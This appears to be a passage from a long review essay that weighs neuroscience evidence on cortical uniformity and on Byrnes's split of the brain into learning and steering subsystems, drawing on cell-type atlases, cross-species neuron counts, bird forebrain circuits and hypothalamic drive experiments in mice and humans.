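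An exponent b above 1 is a surprisingly strong claim. If we combined ten equal nuclei with no cell types in common, the numbers of neurons and types would both increase tenfold, and b would be exactly 1. A higher value requires types in larger regions to have fewer cells on average. The evidence for a scaling law is also thin, since it compares a few regions in one species and depends on where anatomists draw the borders. But the main argument would still hold if b were 0.8 in the steering regions, as long as it was much lower in the learning regions.

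Chen and Macosko explain the difference by the kind of problem each subsystem solves. A general-purpose learner can use the same hardware for faces and music because its content comes from its inputs, but a reflex needs its own hardware. Swallowing, for example, requires a brainstem circuit that activates dozens of muscles in sequence while monitoring breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway. Chen and Macosko compare such circuits to the "business logic" in software, such as the code that applies a tax rule, which programmers must write case by case. Like Byrnes, they treat the steering subsystem as the source of reward, and they suggest that current AI systems lack an equally rich reward function.

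They thank Byrnes for extensive discussions, so their agreement with him is not independent support. The cell counts are still independent, because both atlases were published before the proposal and neither was designed to test it.

The deep brain could have many types for other reasons:

- **Position.** Yao and colleagues could assign neurons to the right subclass 94 per cent of the time using only genes that control other genes, many of which lay out the embryo. In the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, these include the Hox genes, which mark position from head to tail. Some clusters may therefore be the same kind of neuron in different places.
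- **Chemical messages.** Langlieb and colleagues found that the genes which best define a cell type are disproportionately those for neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons use as signals. Two neurons could process their inputs identically and count as different types because they release different peptides.
- **Duplication.** *Spatial omics in the AI era* notes that the nuclei deep inside the cerebellum expanded during evolution through repeated duplication of a basic cell type. Copies like these could drift apart genetically without taking on new jobs.

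Yao and colleagues suggest that the deep brain has many dedicated cell types because it handles survival, is very old and has changed little, while types in the cortex and its neighbours have diversified faster. Chen and Macosko argue almost the reverse, that evolution keeps adding types to the steering subsystem.

We therefore can't use the number of cell types to measure how complicated an animal's drives are. A low count also doesn't show that a region learns from scratch. The thalamus has few types, but Byrnes does not list it among the main parts that learn this way. A region can repeat the same few types because it relays many similar signals.

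The counts are more useful as evidence against evolved modularity. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain many special-purpose circuits specified by the genome, and the cortex looks quite different. If evolution had built cortical modules for faces or for tracking favours in the same way, we would expect each module to have its own distinctive cells. A modularist can reply that cortical modules differ in their wiring instead, but the genome would then have to specify that wiring using much the same set of cells everywhere.

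### How cortical areas differ

Inhibitory neurons are more alike across cortical areas than excitatory neurons are. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and others compared V1 in mice with a frontal area involved in planning movements. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (Granier, Wilmes and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that gene activity varied greatly between the two areas in excitatory cells but not in inhibitory ones. For instance, three genes that mark cells in layers 2 and 3 of V1 don't mark the corresponding cells in the frontal area.

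Langlieb and colleagues found the same tendency in the striatum and cerebellum. Neurons that send long fibres out of a structure were closely related only to neurons nearby, while local neurons had relatives across much wider regions. Long-range excitatory cells might therefore differ between V1 and frontal cortex partly because their fibres go to different places. If so, the differences would be in connections, which the middle position allows to vary, and would not show that the areas compute differently.

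BGI's *Opposing Molecular Gradients Reveal the Hidden Organizational Blueprint* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in April 2026, that looked for an overall pattern in these differences. Researchers at BGI, a Chinese genomics institute, and elsewhere sequenced nearly 500,000 nuclei from 116 areas of the marmoset brain, mapped more than 21 million cells in brain slices, and found two opposing gradients. One set of genes and cell types is concentrated in the primary sensory areas and fades with distance from them. The other is concentrated in the allocortex, the older cortex that includes the hippocampus and areas for smell. Association cortex lies where the two gradients meet.

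A cortical area's position between these extremes accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in its mix of cells, and the same pattern appeared in humans, macaques and mice. We would expect roughly this kind of single, continuous axis if one circuit had adjustable settings. But the other 60 per cent could include differences that the axis can't capture, such as any between V1 and A1, which are both at its sensory end.

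The gradients are present at birth, but the separation between them increases almost sixfold by adulthood. The researchers think sensory experience contributes to this. If it does, some of the differences in adult atlases come from what each area has learned, and a sheet of tissue that started out perfectly uniform would develop some differences too.

King and Weiner (2024), in *Transcriptomic contributions to a modern cytoarchitectonic parcellation of the human cerebral cortex*, also report two opposed sets of genes across 111 human cortical areas. This is weaker support than it seems, because their method would tend to produce two opposed sets from almost any data. They found the main direction in which gene activity varied, then kept the 200 brain-specific genes that followed it most strongly, whether rising or falling. More informatively, they found that the genes specific to their map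 of areas are often involved in ion channels and the transport of molecules across the cell membrane. Ion channels affect how readily a neuron fires, which looks like a setting, but some also help determine when a synapse changes.

*Spatial omics in the AI era* reports that the ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons in macaques shifts steadily from sensory to association areas. Guy Elston found that excitatory cells in layer 3 of the macaque prefrontal cortex have larger, more branched dendrites than those in V1, with many times more spines, the small bumps that receive most excitatory signals, so each cell can combine many more inputs. Under the middle position, this is a difference in capacity, but if dendritic branches process their inputs separately before combining them, as some models assume, it could also change what each cell computes.

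### From three layers to six

Byrnes argues that three-layered and six-layered cortex run versions of one algorithm. The argument depends on a gradual transition between the two, with working tissue at every stage. The marmoset gradients are evidence of such a transition because they place the allocortex and the sensory areas on one continuous axis. Yao's atlas is also evidence, because it shows that the excitatory subclasses of the neocortex have counterparts in the hippocampal region and the olfactory areas.

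The change is less smooth at the border itself, however. Zhang and colleagues found that one major group of excitatory neurons, whose fibres stay within the forebrain, separates cleanly into different subclasses where the neocortex meets the hippocampal region. *Evolutionary convergence and divergence of hippocampal cytoarchitecture between rodents and primates* reports that in macaques and marmosets, the subicular zone, which lies between the hippocampus proper and six-layered cortex, has the most diverse cells in the hippocampal region. Some of its cell types occur only in primates. A simple blend of its two neighbours would not have types of its own. The layers therefore change more gradually than the cells. This doesn't refute the argument, since cells can differ in many genes and still follow the same rule.

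A gradual transition is also possible between two different algorithms if both run in the same tissue. One could perform most of the computation at one end and the other at the opposite end, and the areas in between would function because they ran some of each. The shared toolkit of Marcus and colleagues would allow this.

The argument also commits its defenders to a broader claim than the usual one about cortical uniformity. Byrnes defines the cortex broadly enough to include the hippocampus, so he can accept that it runs a version of the same algorithm. But many neuroscientists think the hippocampus stores single events quickly while the neocortex learns slowly from many examples. If that difference counts as a setting of the algorithm, then "one algorithm" can include very different ways of learning.

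### The canonical circuit

Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin developed the classic account of cortical wiring, in which the same circuit repeats in every area. The circuit's main route runs from layer 4 to the layers above and then down to layer 5. Excitatory cells of the same type also excite one another, so the circuit can amplify a weak input.

Three main classes of inhibitory cell, each named after a gene or protein used to identify it, control this activity. Pvalb cells inhibit excitatory cells at or near the cell body, where inhibition can stop the cell from firing. Sst cells inhibit the outer branches of excitatory cells' dendrites, where they can block particular inputs. VIP cells inhibit other inhibitory cells, which reduces the inhibition of excitatory cells.

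Until recently, researchers had to piece this circuit together from small samples of cells. They can now cut tissue into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace the fibres from one slice to the next. Granier and colleagues review the resulting reconstructions, which include a complete column of mouse touch cortex, a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and another of human temporal cortex.

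The touch-cortex map confirmed the strong connections between excitatory cells of the same type and showed the same arrangement of inhibitory cells in every layer. But the main route is less linear than the classic account suggests. Layer 4 also connects strongly and directly to layer 5, some layer 5 cells send signals back up to layers 2 and 3, and other experiments have shown that the thalamus can activate layer 5 without going through layer 4.

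Connections are also much more selective than the older diagrams implied. Neurons whose fibres touch do not always form a synapse, partly because synapse formation depends on the types of both cells. Even within the Sst class, different types inhibit different target cells and connect to different parts of them.

Connections between areas follow repeated patterns too. In primates, fibres carrying signals forward from the senses start mainly in layers 3 and 5, and those carrying signals back start mainly in layers 2 and 6. Granier and colleagues believe a few such patterns can describe most cortical wiring, and say the repetition suggests a single "algorithmic motif".

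However, the reconstructions so far support a common circuit less directly than they might seem to. A complete map of one column in touch cortex shows how that column works, but nobody has yet made a comparable map of prefrontal cortex, where Marcus and colleagues would most expect to find different local circuits.

Cells of one type can also belong to separate circuits. In the upper layers of mouse V1, some excitatory cells send fibres to one higher visual area and others to another, and the two groups have little contact with each other. Both groups look like a single broad type in the atlases. Counting types would miss this division, as well as any difference between areas that lies only in how their cells are connected.

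Even a perfect wiring map would leave out the learning rule. In Granier and colleagues' proposed modelling framework, one table lists which cell types connect, and another lists which areas connect. The modeller must separately supply equations for how each kind of connection affects the receiving cell and how it changes with learning. Two areas with identical tables could therefore learn differently, as Marcus and colleagues warned. Granier and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear whether cortical circuits calculate the difference between a prediction and the actual input, which is the central operation in some theories of how the cortex learns.

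## Comparing brains across species

Researchers can also compare species to see what changed when some animals became more intelligent than their relatives. If the cortex is one general learner, evolution could have produced more intelligent animals mainly by enlarging it, but if it is a set of specialised parts, evolution would probably have had to add new ones.

### Counting neurons instead of weighing brains

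For a long time researchers compared brains by size, but animals with larger brains aren't always more capable. A capybara's brain weighs 75 grams and a capuchin monkey's only 52, yet the monkey is far more inventive. To correct for this, researchers usually compared an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Humans come first on this measure, but capuchins score higher than gorillas, even though gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

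In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a quick way to count neurons. It turns brain tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei. Researchers count the nuclei in a few drops and use a stain to tell which came from neurons. With this method, Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, found that brain mass M grows with the number of neurons N at different rates in different groups of mammals:

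M ∝ N^b

The exponent b is about 1.55 in rodents and 1.06 in primates. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons would be 35 times as heavy, because its neurons would also be larger on average, while a primate brain would be only 11 times as heavy. This explains why the capuchin has more neurons in its cortex than the capybara, 1.1 billion compared with 0.3 billion.

Herculano-Houzel then calculated what a human-sized brain would contain under each rule. She had fitted the rules without human data, so comparing these predictions with actual human brains tests the rules.

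| Neurons (billions) | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Primate brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Human brain (counted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 | 93 | 86 |
| Cortex | 2 | 25 | 16 |
| Cerebellum | 10 | 61 | 69 |

Suzana Herculano-Houzel concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) brought her argument to AI safety readers in a 2014 interview, *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*.

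The match is good for the whole brain but much worse for the cortex, which has about a third fewer neurons than predicted. The human cortical count is also uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Still, the counts are fairly strong evidence that humans don't have far more cortical neurons than expected for a primate with a brain this size.

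Elephants complicate the idea that intelligence depends on the number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel speculated in 2009 that elephants had far fewer neurons than humans. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion, three times the human total. But 251 billion of these were in the cerebellum, which leaves at most about 6 billion for the cortex. The idea therefore fits elephants only if intelligence depends on the number of cortical neurons, not the total.

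### How humans differ from other apes

Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. Chen and Macosko think the cortex grew so quickly after our ancestors split from chimpanzees' because its progenitor cells multiplied more, which added copies of an existing template. A small change in the timing of cell division might have been enough. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes experiments with organoids, small balls of developing brain tissue grown in a dish, in which human progenitors spent longer on one stage of cell division than chimpanzee progenitors did.

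Other findings suggest that humans don't just have more of the same cells. Lou Beaulieu-Laroche, Mark Harnett and others recorded from layer 5 neurons in ten mammals, and reported in 2021 that human cells had fewer ion channels than expected from the trend across the other nine species. This could save energy, but it could also change how each cell combines its inputs. The timing of brain development after birth also differs. When researchers put *SRGAP2C*, a gene that arose by duplication in our ancestors, into mouse neurons, the neurons' synapses mature more slowly and end up more numerous.

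In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad and others compared gene activity in a patch of temporal cortex in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and two kinds of monkey. The three apes had nearly the same cell types in similar proportions. But gene activity in chimpanzees' neurons was more like that of gorillas than that of humans, even though chimpanzees are more closely related to humans. Gene activity must therefore have changed unusually fast in the human line.

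It is hard to know which of these differences matter for intelligence, because species often differ in such ways. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2026), in *Comparative transcriptomics reveals differences in cortical cell type organization*, compared V1 in mice and opossums. Two groups of excitatory cells, one in the upper layers and one in layer 5, differ more from each other in mice than in opossums, but no one concludes from this that mice are far more intelligent. Some supposedly human features have also turned out to be more widespread. Von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells once thought to occur only in humans and other apes, are also found in whales and elephants.

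Most of the known human changes seem to be adjustments to settings such as how many cells form, how easily they fire, and how long their synapses take to mature, which fits the middle position. But old cell types can form new circuits, and *A Connectomic Hypothesis* argues that humans have more cortical areas as well as more neurons. A new area can be interpreted as more of the same cortex with different connections, which fits uniformity, or as a new part, which fits modularity.

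### Crows and parrots

Birds are a better test because they have no six-layered cortex. Their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 320 million years ago and had a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. The pallium became mostly cortex in mammals, but in birds it forms clumps of neurons. The hyperpallium lies on top, and beneath it is a large bulge called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), whose counterpart in mammals is disputed.

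Crows and parrots nevertheless solve problems that most monkeys fail to solve. In one test, an experimenter hides food in a cup, moves the cup behind a screen, leaves the food there and shows the animal the empty cup. The animal has to work out that the food is behind the screen. *Oriental pied hornbills (Anthracoceros albirostris) solve invisible displacement tasks* (2024) notes that among non-human primates only the great apes have convincingly passed tests of this kind, while most of the parrots and corvids (the crow family) tested pass, although doves and tits do not.

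Neuron counts partly explain how such small brains manage this. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) reports that parrots and songbirds (which include crows) have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass.

Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, asked whether it matters where those neurons are. They compared two species of crow and the rook with chickens, pigeons and ostriches. The ostrich's pallium weighs more than three times as much as a crow's but has fewer neurons, about 200 million in each hemisphere compared with over 300 million. Chickens and pigeons have fewer than 100 million. The difference between corvids and ostriches was larger in the mesopallium and nidopallium, which mostly combine information from other areas, and where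 corvids had twice as many neurons. The study had only four birds per species, and the rook was the only corvid with reliably more pallial neurons overall than the ostrich. Ostriches may also seem less intelligent partly because few people have tested them.

Flexible intelligence evidently does not require six layers, but birds might still have the cortex's circuit in another form. Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020) looked for it in pigeons and barn owls in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*. They used polarised light to map the direction of fibres in pigeon brain slices, and injected tracers in both species to follow the connections. In the hyperpallium and the sensory parts of the DVR, most fibres crossed at right angles, as they do in the cortex. A similar small circuit recurred in the areas for vision, hearing and touch. In this circuit, one group of cells receives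 signals from the thalamus, as layer 4 does, and exchanges signals with groups stacked above it, some of which connect to distant areas. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, have since shown that two of these groups in the pigeon's visual system connect in both directions, with the forward route dominant.

But Stacho and colleagues found this pattern only in the sensory areas. In the areas for association and movement, they found an irregular patchwork of fibres. One of these areas is the nidopallium caudolaterale, which *Input and Output Connections of the Crow Nidopallium Caudolaterale* (2024) describes as a functional analogue of the prefrontal cortex.

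The different layouts of the bird's planning and sensory areas complicate the inference from similar tissue to a common algorithm. Both areas may run the same algorithm, in which case layout is a poor guide to the algorithm in mammals too. Or they may run different ones, and a crow's intelligence doesn't depend on a uniform pallium. The mammalian cortex could still be uniform either way, since its layers and columns extend well beyond the sensory areas.

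### One origin or two?

Stacho and colleagues thought birds and mammals probably inherited their sensory circuits from a common ancestor. Three papers published in *Science* in 2025 complicated the question.

Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues argue in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* that the circuits evolved separately. To work out when and where each part of the circuit forms, they gave embryos a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. In the chick's DVR, the cells that receive signals from the thalamus are among the first to appear, whereas in the mouse's cortex other cells appear earlier. The DVR also grows from a part of the embryonic pallium that in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and areas for smell. One progenitor in a mouse can produce every type of excitatory cell in the circuit, while a chick needs at least two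 progenitors in different places.

Marco Grillo, a co-author, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). The argument for separate origins assumes that animals that inherit a circuit also inherit the way it develops. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out that the adult circuit stayed the same because it was useful while its development drifted, but they consider separate origins the simpler explanation.

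The other two papers compared cell types. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, but that excitatory types have diverged outside the hippocampal region. There are exceptions, such as neurons in the bird's mesopallium, whose gene activity resembles that of cells in the deep layers of the cortex. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* found the same resemblance by using neural networks to compare the stretches of DNA that control which genes are active. The circuits may therefore be partly inherited and partly new. Researchers were still debating which parts of the pallium correspond across species when *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary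 blueprints* appeared in September 2026.

If birds and mammals inherited the same circuit, it has survived 320 million years of changes in layout, and the six layers of the mammalian cortex are just one way to arrange it. That would fit the idea that evolution scaled up an old, general-purpose algorithm in both groups. However, the circuit would then have evolved only once, so birds and mammals would count as a single case, and we couldn't tell whether other circuits would have worked as well.

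Separate origins would suggest that few designs do this job well. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues favour this view and support it with a simulation in which networks grow at the rates the team measured in embryos. In both species, networks grown in the real order scored higher on a mathematical measure of network structure than networks grown in shuffled orders. The simulation is weak support because it connected neurons at random. Also, a design that processes sights and sounds well may not be good for planning.

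The second paper, on pallial cell types in birds, has a result that bears more directly on uniformity within a single brain. It reports that gene activity in the hyperpallium and nidopallium becomes much more alike late in development, even though the two areas come from different parts of the embryo. Areas can evidently become similar without starting out the same. Both contain sensory regions, though, so they may become alike because they do similar work.

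### The forebrain's share of the brain

In *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (2026), Byrnes argues that scale matters by comparing how much of the brain's volume the telencephalon, which consists mainly of the pallium and striatum, takes up in different species. The share is 87 per cent in humans, 79 in chimpanzees, 77 in some parrots, 51 in chickens, 45 in crocodiles and 22 in frogs. He infers that recognisably flexible intelligence requires a massively scaled-up learning subsystem.

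The order is suggestive, but a share of brain volume is weak evidence. Suppose a chimpanzee's brain weighs 400 grams and a human's 1,500. Byrnes's figures would then make the human telencephalon about four times as large as the chimpanzee's, and the rest of the brain more than twice as large. The telencephalon's share differs by only eight percentage points between the two species, which gives little idea of either difference in size.

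A region's share of brain volume is also a poor guide to its share of neurons. The human cortex makes up 82 per cent of the brain's mass but has only 19 per cent of its neurons. Across 18 mammal species, Herculano-Houzel found no correlation between the cortex's share of brain mass and its share of neurons. The telencephalon also excludes the cerebellum, which has 80 per cent of the human brain's neurons and which Byrnes himself counts as part of the learning subsystem.

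Her absolute counts support his conclusion better. As brain size increases across species, the number of neurons rises much faster in the cortex and cerebellum than in the other regions, which include the hypothalamus and brainstem.

### The insect mushroom body

Byrnes extends the idea of a learning subsystem to insects, as do Chen and Macosko. Insects have a pair of structures called mushroom bodies. In fruit flies, these learn which smells predict something good or bad. Each mushroom body has about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, and a smell activates a small fraction of them. Dopamine neurons signal reward or punishment, which changes the connections from the active Kenyon cells to output neurons that make the fly approach or retreat. Smell signals also go to a second region, the lateral horn, which handles innate responses. Byrnes sees the same division of labour between the mushroom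 bodies and the lateral horn as between the cortex and the brainstem.

He also thinks the mushroom body and the cortex seem to share an origin, but this is disputed. The best-known evidence is a 2010 study by Raju Tomer, Detlev Arendt and others, which showed that a marine worm's developing mushroom bodies activate a combination of genes similar to that in the vertebrate pallium. But evolution can reuse a set of genes in unrelated structures, and Sarah Farris argued in 2011 that the mushroom body's wiring is more like the cerebellum's. Byrnes estimates that our last common ancestor with insects lived 700 million years ago, more than twice as long ago as our last common ancestor with birds, and researchers disagree even about which parts of the pallium birds and mammals share.

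Cortical uniformity doesn't depend on whether the mushroom body and the cortex share an evolutionary origin. Even if the mushroom body evolved independently, it would still be an example of a repetitive learning circuit working alongside innate ones.

### What correlations between species can't show

Related species are not independent pieces of evidence. The crows and the rook that Ströckens and colleagues studied all belong to one genus, so they may have inherited both their high neuron counts and their cleverness from a single ancestor. If so, the three corvids are closer to one observation than to three. Statistical methods can correct for shared ancestry, but Herculano-Houzel deliberately didn't use them for her scaling rules, because she wanted to know how many neurons a brain of a given mass contains. Omitting the correction is reasonable for that question, but not for deciding whether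 more neurons make an animal cleverer.

Herculano-Houzel also set body size aside. A larger body may need more neurons to control its muscles and sense its skin, so raw counts could overstate how many a large animal has available for thinking. But corrections for body size depend on which species are compared. The human brain is over three times as large as expected for body size when compared with monkeys and apes, but it deviates by only 10 per cent in her sample, which left out the great apes.

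Wiring tends to change along with neuron number. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* (2018) describes an enlarged relay between the forebrain and the cerebellum in parrots, which have an unusually high ratio of pallial to cerebellar neurons. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) lists four features that complex cognition in birds may require: a large number of associative neurons, an area like the prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of dopamine to associative areas, and patterns of activity suited to working memory. If clever birds have all four, comparing them with other birds won't reveal how much the number of neurons contributes to their cognition.

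The length of childhood is another confounding factor, because animals with more neurons usually also have more time to train them. Large-brained primates grow up slowly, and young crows and parrots depend on their parents for weeks or months, while a chick walks and pecks for itself within a day or so of hatching.

An experiment can change one factor and leave most of the others alone. Lei Xing, Wieland Huttner and others came close to this in 2021 with mice that carried *ARHGAP11B*, a gene found only in humans that increases the number of cortical progenitors. The mice grew a larger cortex with more neurons in its upper layers, and did better than ordinary mice on a test of flexible memory. The gene might also have changed how the neurons worked. Testing mice in which the gene became active only after the neurons had formed would help rule that out.

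## Innate drives and reward signals in the hypothalamus and brainstem

Extra cortical neurons may help an animal learn, but they don't determine what it wants. Squirrels and humans both have a cortex, yet squirrels bury nuts and humans seek status. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes attributes the difference to what each animal's steering subsystem rewards. His explanation requires that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain circuits that produce drives without prior learning, and that signals from these circuits reach the parts of the brain that learn.

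### Two subsystems instead of three layers

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which does not. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he estimates that the cortex and striatum make up about 80 per cent of the human brain's volume, and the cerebellum about 10 per cent. He defines the cortex and striatum broadly, to include the hippocampus and the amygdala. The steering subsystem includes the hypothalamus, the brainstem and a few smaller structures, such as parts of the pallidum. Until 2024 he counted the whole pallidum as part of the learning subsystem, and he expects to find other small exceptions.

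The scheme resembles the triune brain theory, which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan made popular in the 1960s and 1970s. In that theory, the brain has three layers that evolved one after another: a reptilian core, a limbic system and a neocortex. Neuroscientists have abandoned the triune brain theory, partly because the earliest vertebrates had precursors of all three layers half a billion years ago. The scheme also groups brain structures differently than the triune brain theory does.

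| Structure | Triune brain | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | Neocortex | Learning |
| Hippocampus and amygdala | Limbic system | Learning |
| Hypothalamus | Limbic system | Steering |
| Striatum | Reptilian core | Learning |
| Brainstem | Reptilian core | Steering |

Byrnes divides brain structures by how they come to be useful, not by their age. Chen and Macosko attribute compassion, curiosity and social bonding, along with hunger and thirst, to innate drives in the steering subsystem, so the division doesn't separate base desires from noble ones.

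Each subsystem has its own sensory processing. The learning subsystem has the visual cortex, and the steering subsystem has the superior colliculus. Taste likewise has both an area of cortex and a cluster of cells in the medulla. The neuroscientist David Linden considers this duplication a sign of clumsy design, but Byrnes thinks it is necessary. Suppose natural selection favours mice that run from a dark shape expanding overhead. The genome can connect a detector for this shape to a circuit for running only if it can specify which neurons form the detector. It can't do that in a visual cortex that learns from scratch, because learning determines which neurons, if any, come to respond to the shape. But no fixed detector could have evolved for something as specific as the smell of one particular tree.

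This argument assumes that the cortex learns from scratch, so it can't also be evidence for that claim. But it does predict that innate responses to sights will survive the loss of the visual cortex.

### Switching on hunger and thirst

Researchers can test whether a circuit produces a drive by activating it in an animal whose needs are already met. With optogenetics, they give chosen neurons the gene for a light-sensitive protein, then make them fire by shining light through an optical fibre.

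AgRP neurons, named after a protein they make, are neurons in the hypothalamus that become more active when a mouse goes without food. They fall silent within seconds when the mouse sees or smells food, often before it takes a bite. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2016) investigates how neurons that fall silent so early could make a mouse eat. The researchers used light to stimulate the neurons in well-fed mice while no food was available, then turned off the light and offered food.

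Stimulating the neurons with light for one minute raised the amount the mice ate from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and the effect levelled off at about 30 minutes of stimulation. Every mouse responded on its first trial, so the mice didn't have to learn this response. After an hour of light, mice that had learned to press a lever for food pressed it 223 times and a dummy lever 28 times. The neurons therefore create a motive that the animal can satisfy with a learned skill, rather than just triggering chewing and swallowing.

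Thirst works differently from hunger. The neurons that drive it are in the subfornical organ, which monitors the concentration of the blood. When Chen and colleagues stimulated these neurons in mice that had drunk their fill, the mice licked a water spout 508 times, while unstimulated mice licked it three times. But an hour of stimulation before the water became available had no effect. Stimulating the hunger neurons was rewarding in these experiments, whereas *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reports that stimulating the subfornical organ is aversive. Hunger and thirst produce similar behavior but seem to have quite different mechanisms, which fits the view that the steering subsystem needs a separate circuit for each job.

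However, an innate circuit may be replaceable early in life. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* notes that adult mice starve to death if researchers destroy their AgRP neurons, but destroying the same neurons in newborns barely affects feeding. The young brain evidently has, or can develop, another way to produce hunger.

### From a shadow overhead to an escape

The best test of Byrnes's prediction about vision is how mice respond to an approaching bird. Shang, Chen and colleagues showed an expanding dark disc to 58 male mice that had never seen one (*Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, 2018). Forty-four ran and then froze, and the other 14 froze immediately. They typically reacted within about a sixth of a second. The responses depend on a class of neurons in the superior colliculus that send signals along two routes. Activating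 the route to another part of the midbrain made mice run and then freeze, while activating the route to the thalamus made them freeze without running.

The position of the disc also affects how mice respond. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice fled from discs overhead in 75 per cent of trials but from discs at the side in only 53 per cent, and they fled more slowly when the disc was at the side.

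The decision to run takes place where the superior colliculus connects to the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region that launches the escape. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Fright and flight* (2018), this connection is weak and unreliable, so it acts as a threshold that only a strong, sustained signal can cross. Inhibitory neurons in the periaqueductal gray can move the threshold, which makes escape flexible even though it needs no learning. *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape* (Stempel, Evans and colleagues, 2024) reports that activating these neurons as a threat appeared reduced mice's escapes from 88 to 13 per cent of trials. When the threat was a faint disc, silencing the neurons raised escapes from 28 to 78 per cent.

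The visual cortex seems to contribute little to this response. In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) silenced several visual areas beyond V1 in mice that had not seen the disc before, and the mice were just as likely to flee.

Fear of heights also does not require V1. In *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights*, Shang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put mice on an open platform 30 centimetres high. The mice crept to the edge, looked over, drew back and trembled. In the dark, they behaved the same at every height, so the fear depends on vision. The signal travels to the periaqueductal gray from the ventral lateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a small, mostly inhibitory region beside the thalamus that receives input directly from the eyes.

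### Parenting and company

The hypothalamus also contains circuits for social behaviour. Virgin male mice often attack pups, but *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior* notes that after mating and living with a female, they carry stray pups back to the nest. This change involves neurons at the front of the hypothalamus that make the signalling molecule galanin. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* describes experiments in which destroying these neurons severely impaired parenting in both sexes, and stimulating them with light stopped virgin males from attacking pups. Males apparently have at least part of the parenting circuit before they have young, and sexual experience changes whether it controls their behaviour.

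Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the shared-toolkit proposal with Marcus and Dean, supports Byrnes's scheme in the magazine Asterisk. He highlights work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant. Much as thirst drives a mouse to look for water, this unpleasantness drives an isolated mouse to seek others and interact with them more than usual when it finds them.

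### Emotions evoked in people

Stimulating an animal's hypothalamus near its ventromedial part makes the animal attack, which scientists long called "sham rage", but the animal can't report what it feels. Parvizi, Veit and colleagues (2022) stimulated the corresponding place in a patient with electrodes in 170 brain regions (*Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus*). The patient felt profound shame, sadness and fear, but no anger. The team confirmed the effect with sham stimulation and by varying the dose.

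Electrical current in the hypothalamus can produce shame, which is surprising because shame usually depends on ideas about what other people think. However, single pulses there also evoked responses in the amygdala, hippocampus, insula and parts of the frontal cortex, any of which might be necessary for the feeling. The finding also comes from only one person.

In a larger study, *Mapping autonomic mood and cognitive effects*, Neudorfer and others examined 58 people with mild Alzheimer's disease who had received stimulation in and around the hypothalamus. Their 627 bodily and behavioural responses formed a rough map, with different symptoms clustering at different stimulation sites.

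Stimulating the learning subsystem can evoke emotions too. *Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex* reports that stimulation evoked fear mostly at sites in the amygdala and hippocampus, and seldom in the lateral neocortex. In *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation*, stimulating seven electrode contacts in the hippocampus and insula of three patients evoked low mood. Stimulating a site might evoke an emotion because the site generates it or because it is connected to another site that does, so stimulation alone can't establish where drives originate.

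Removing tissue is a better test of whether a brain region is necessary, but early attempts were crude. The history *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands* reports that the psychiatrist Jules Masserman still saw emotional behaviour in cats after removing the hypothalamus. When he stimulated it in intact cats, they showed signs of emotion but kept drinking milk or licking their fur. He concluded that the hypothalamus produces mechanical displays and not real emotions. The hunger experiments count against this as a general rule, because a mouse that presses a lever 223 times for food is clearly pursuing something.

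### Dopamine and prediction errors

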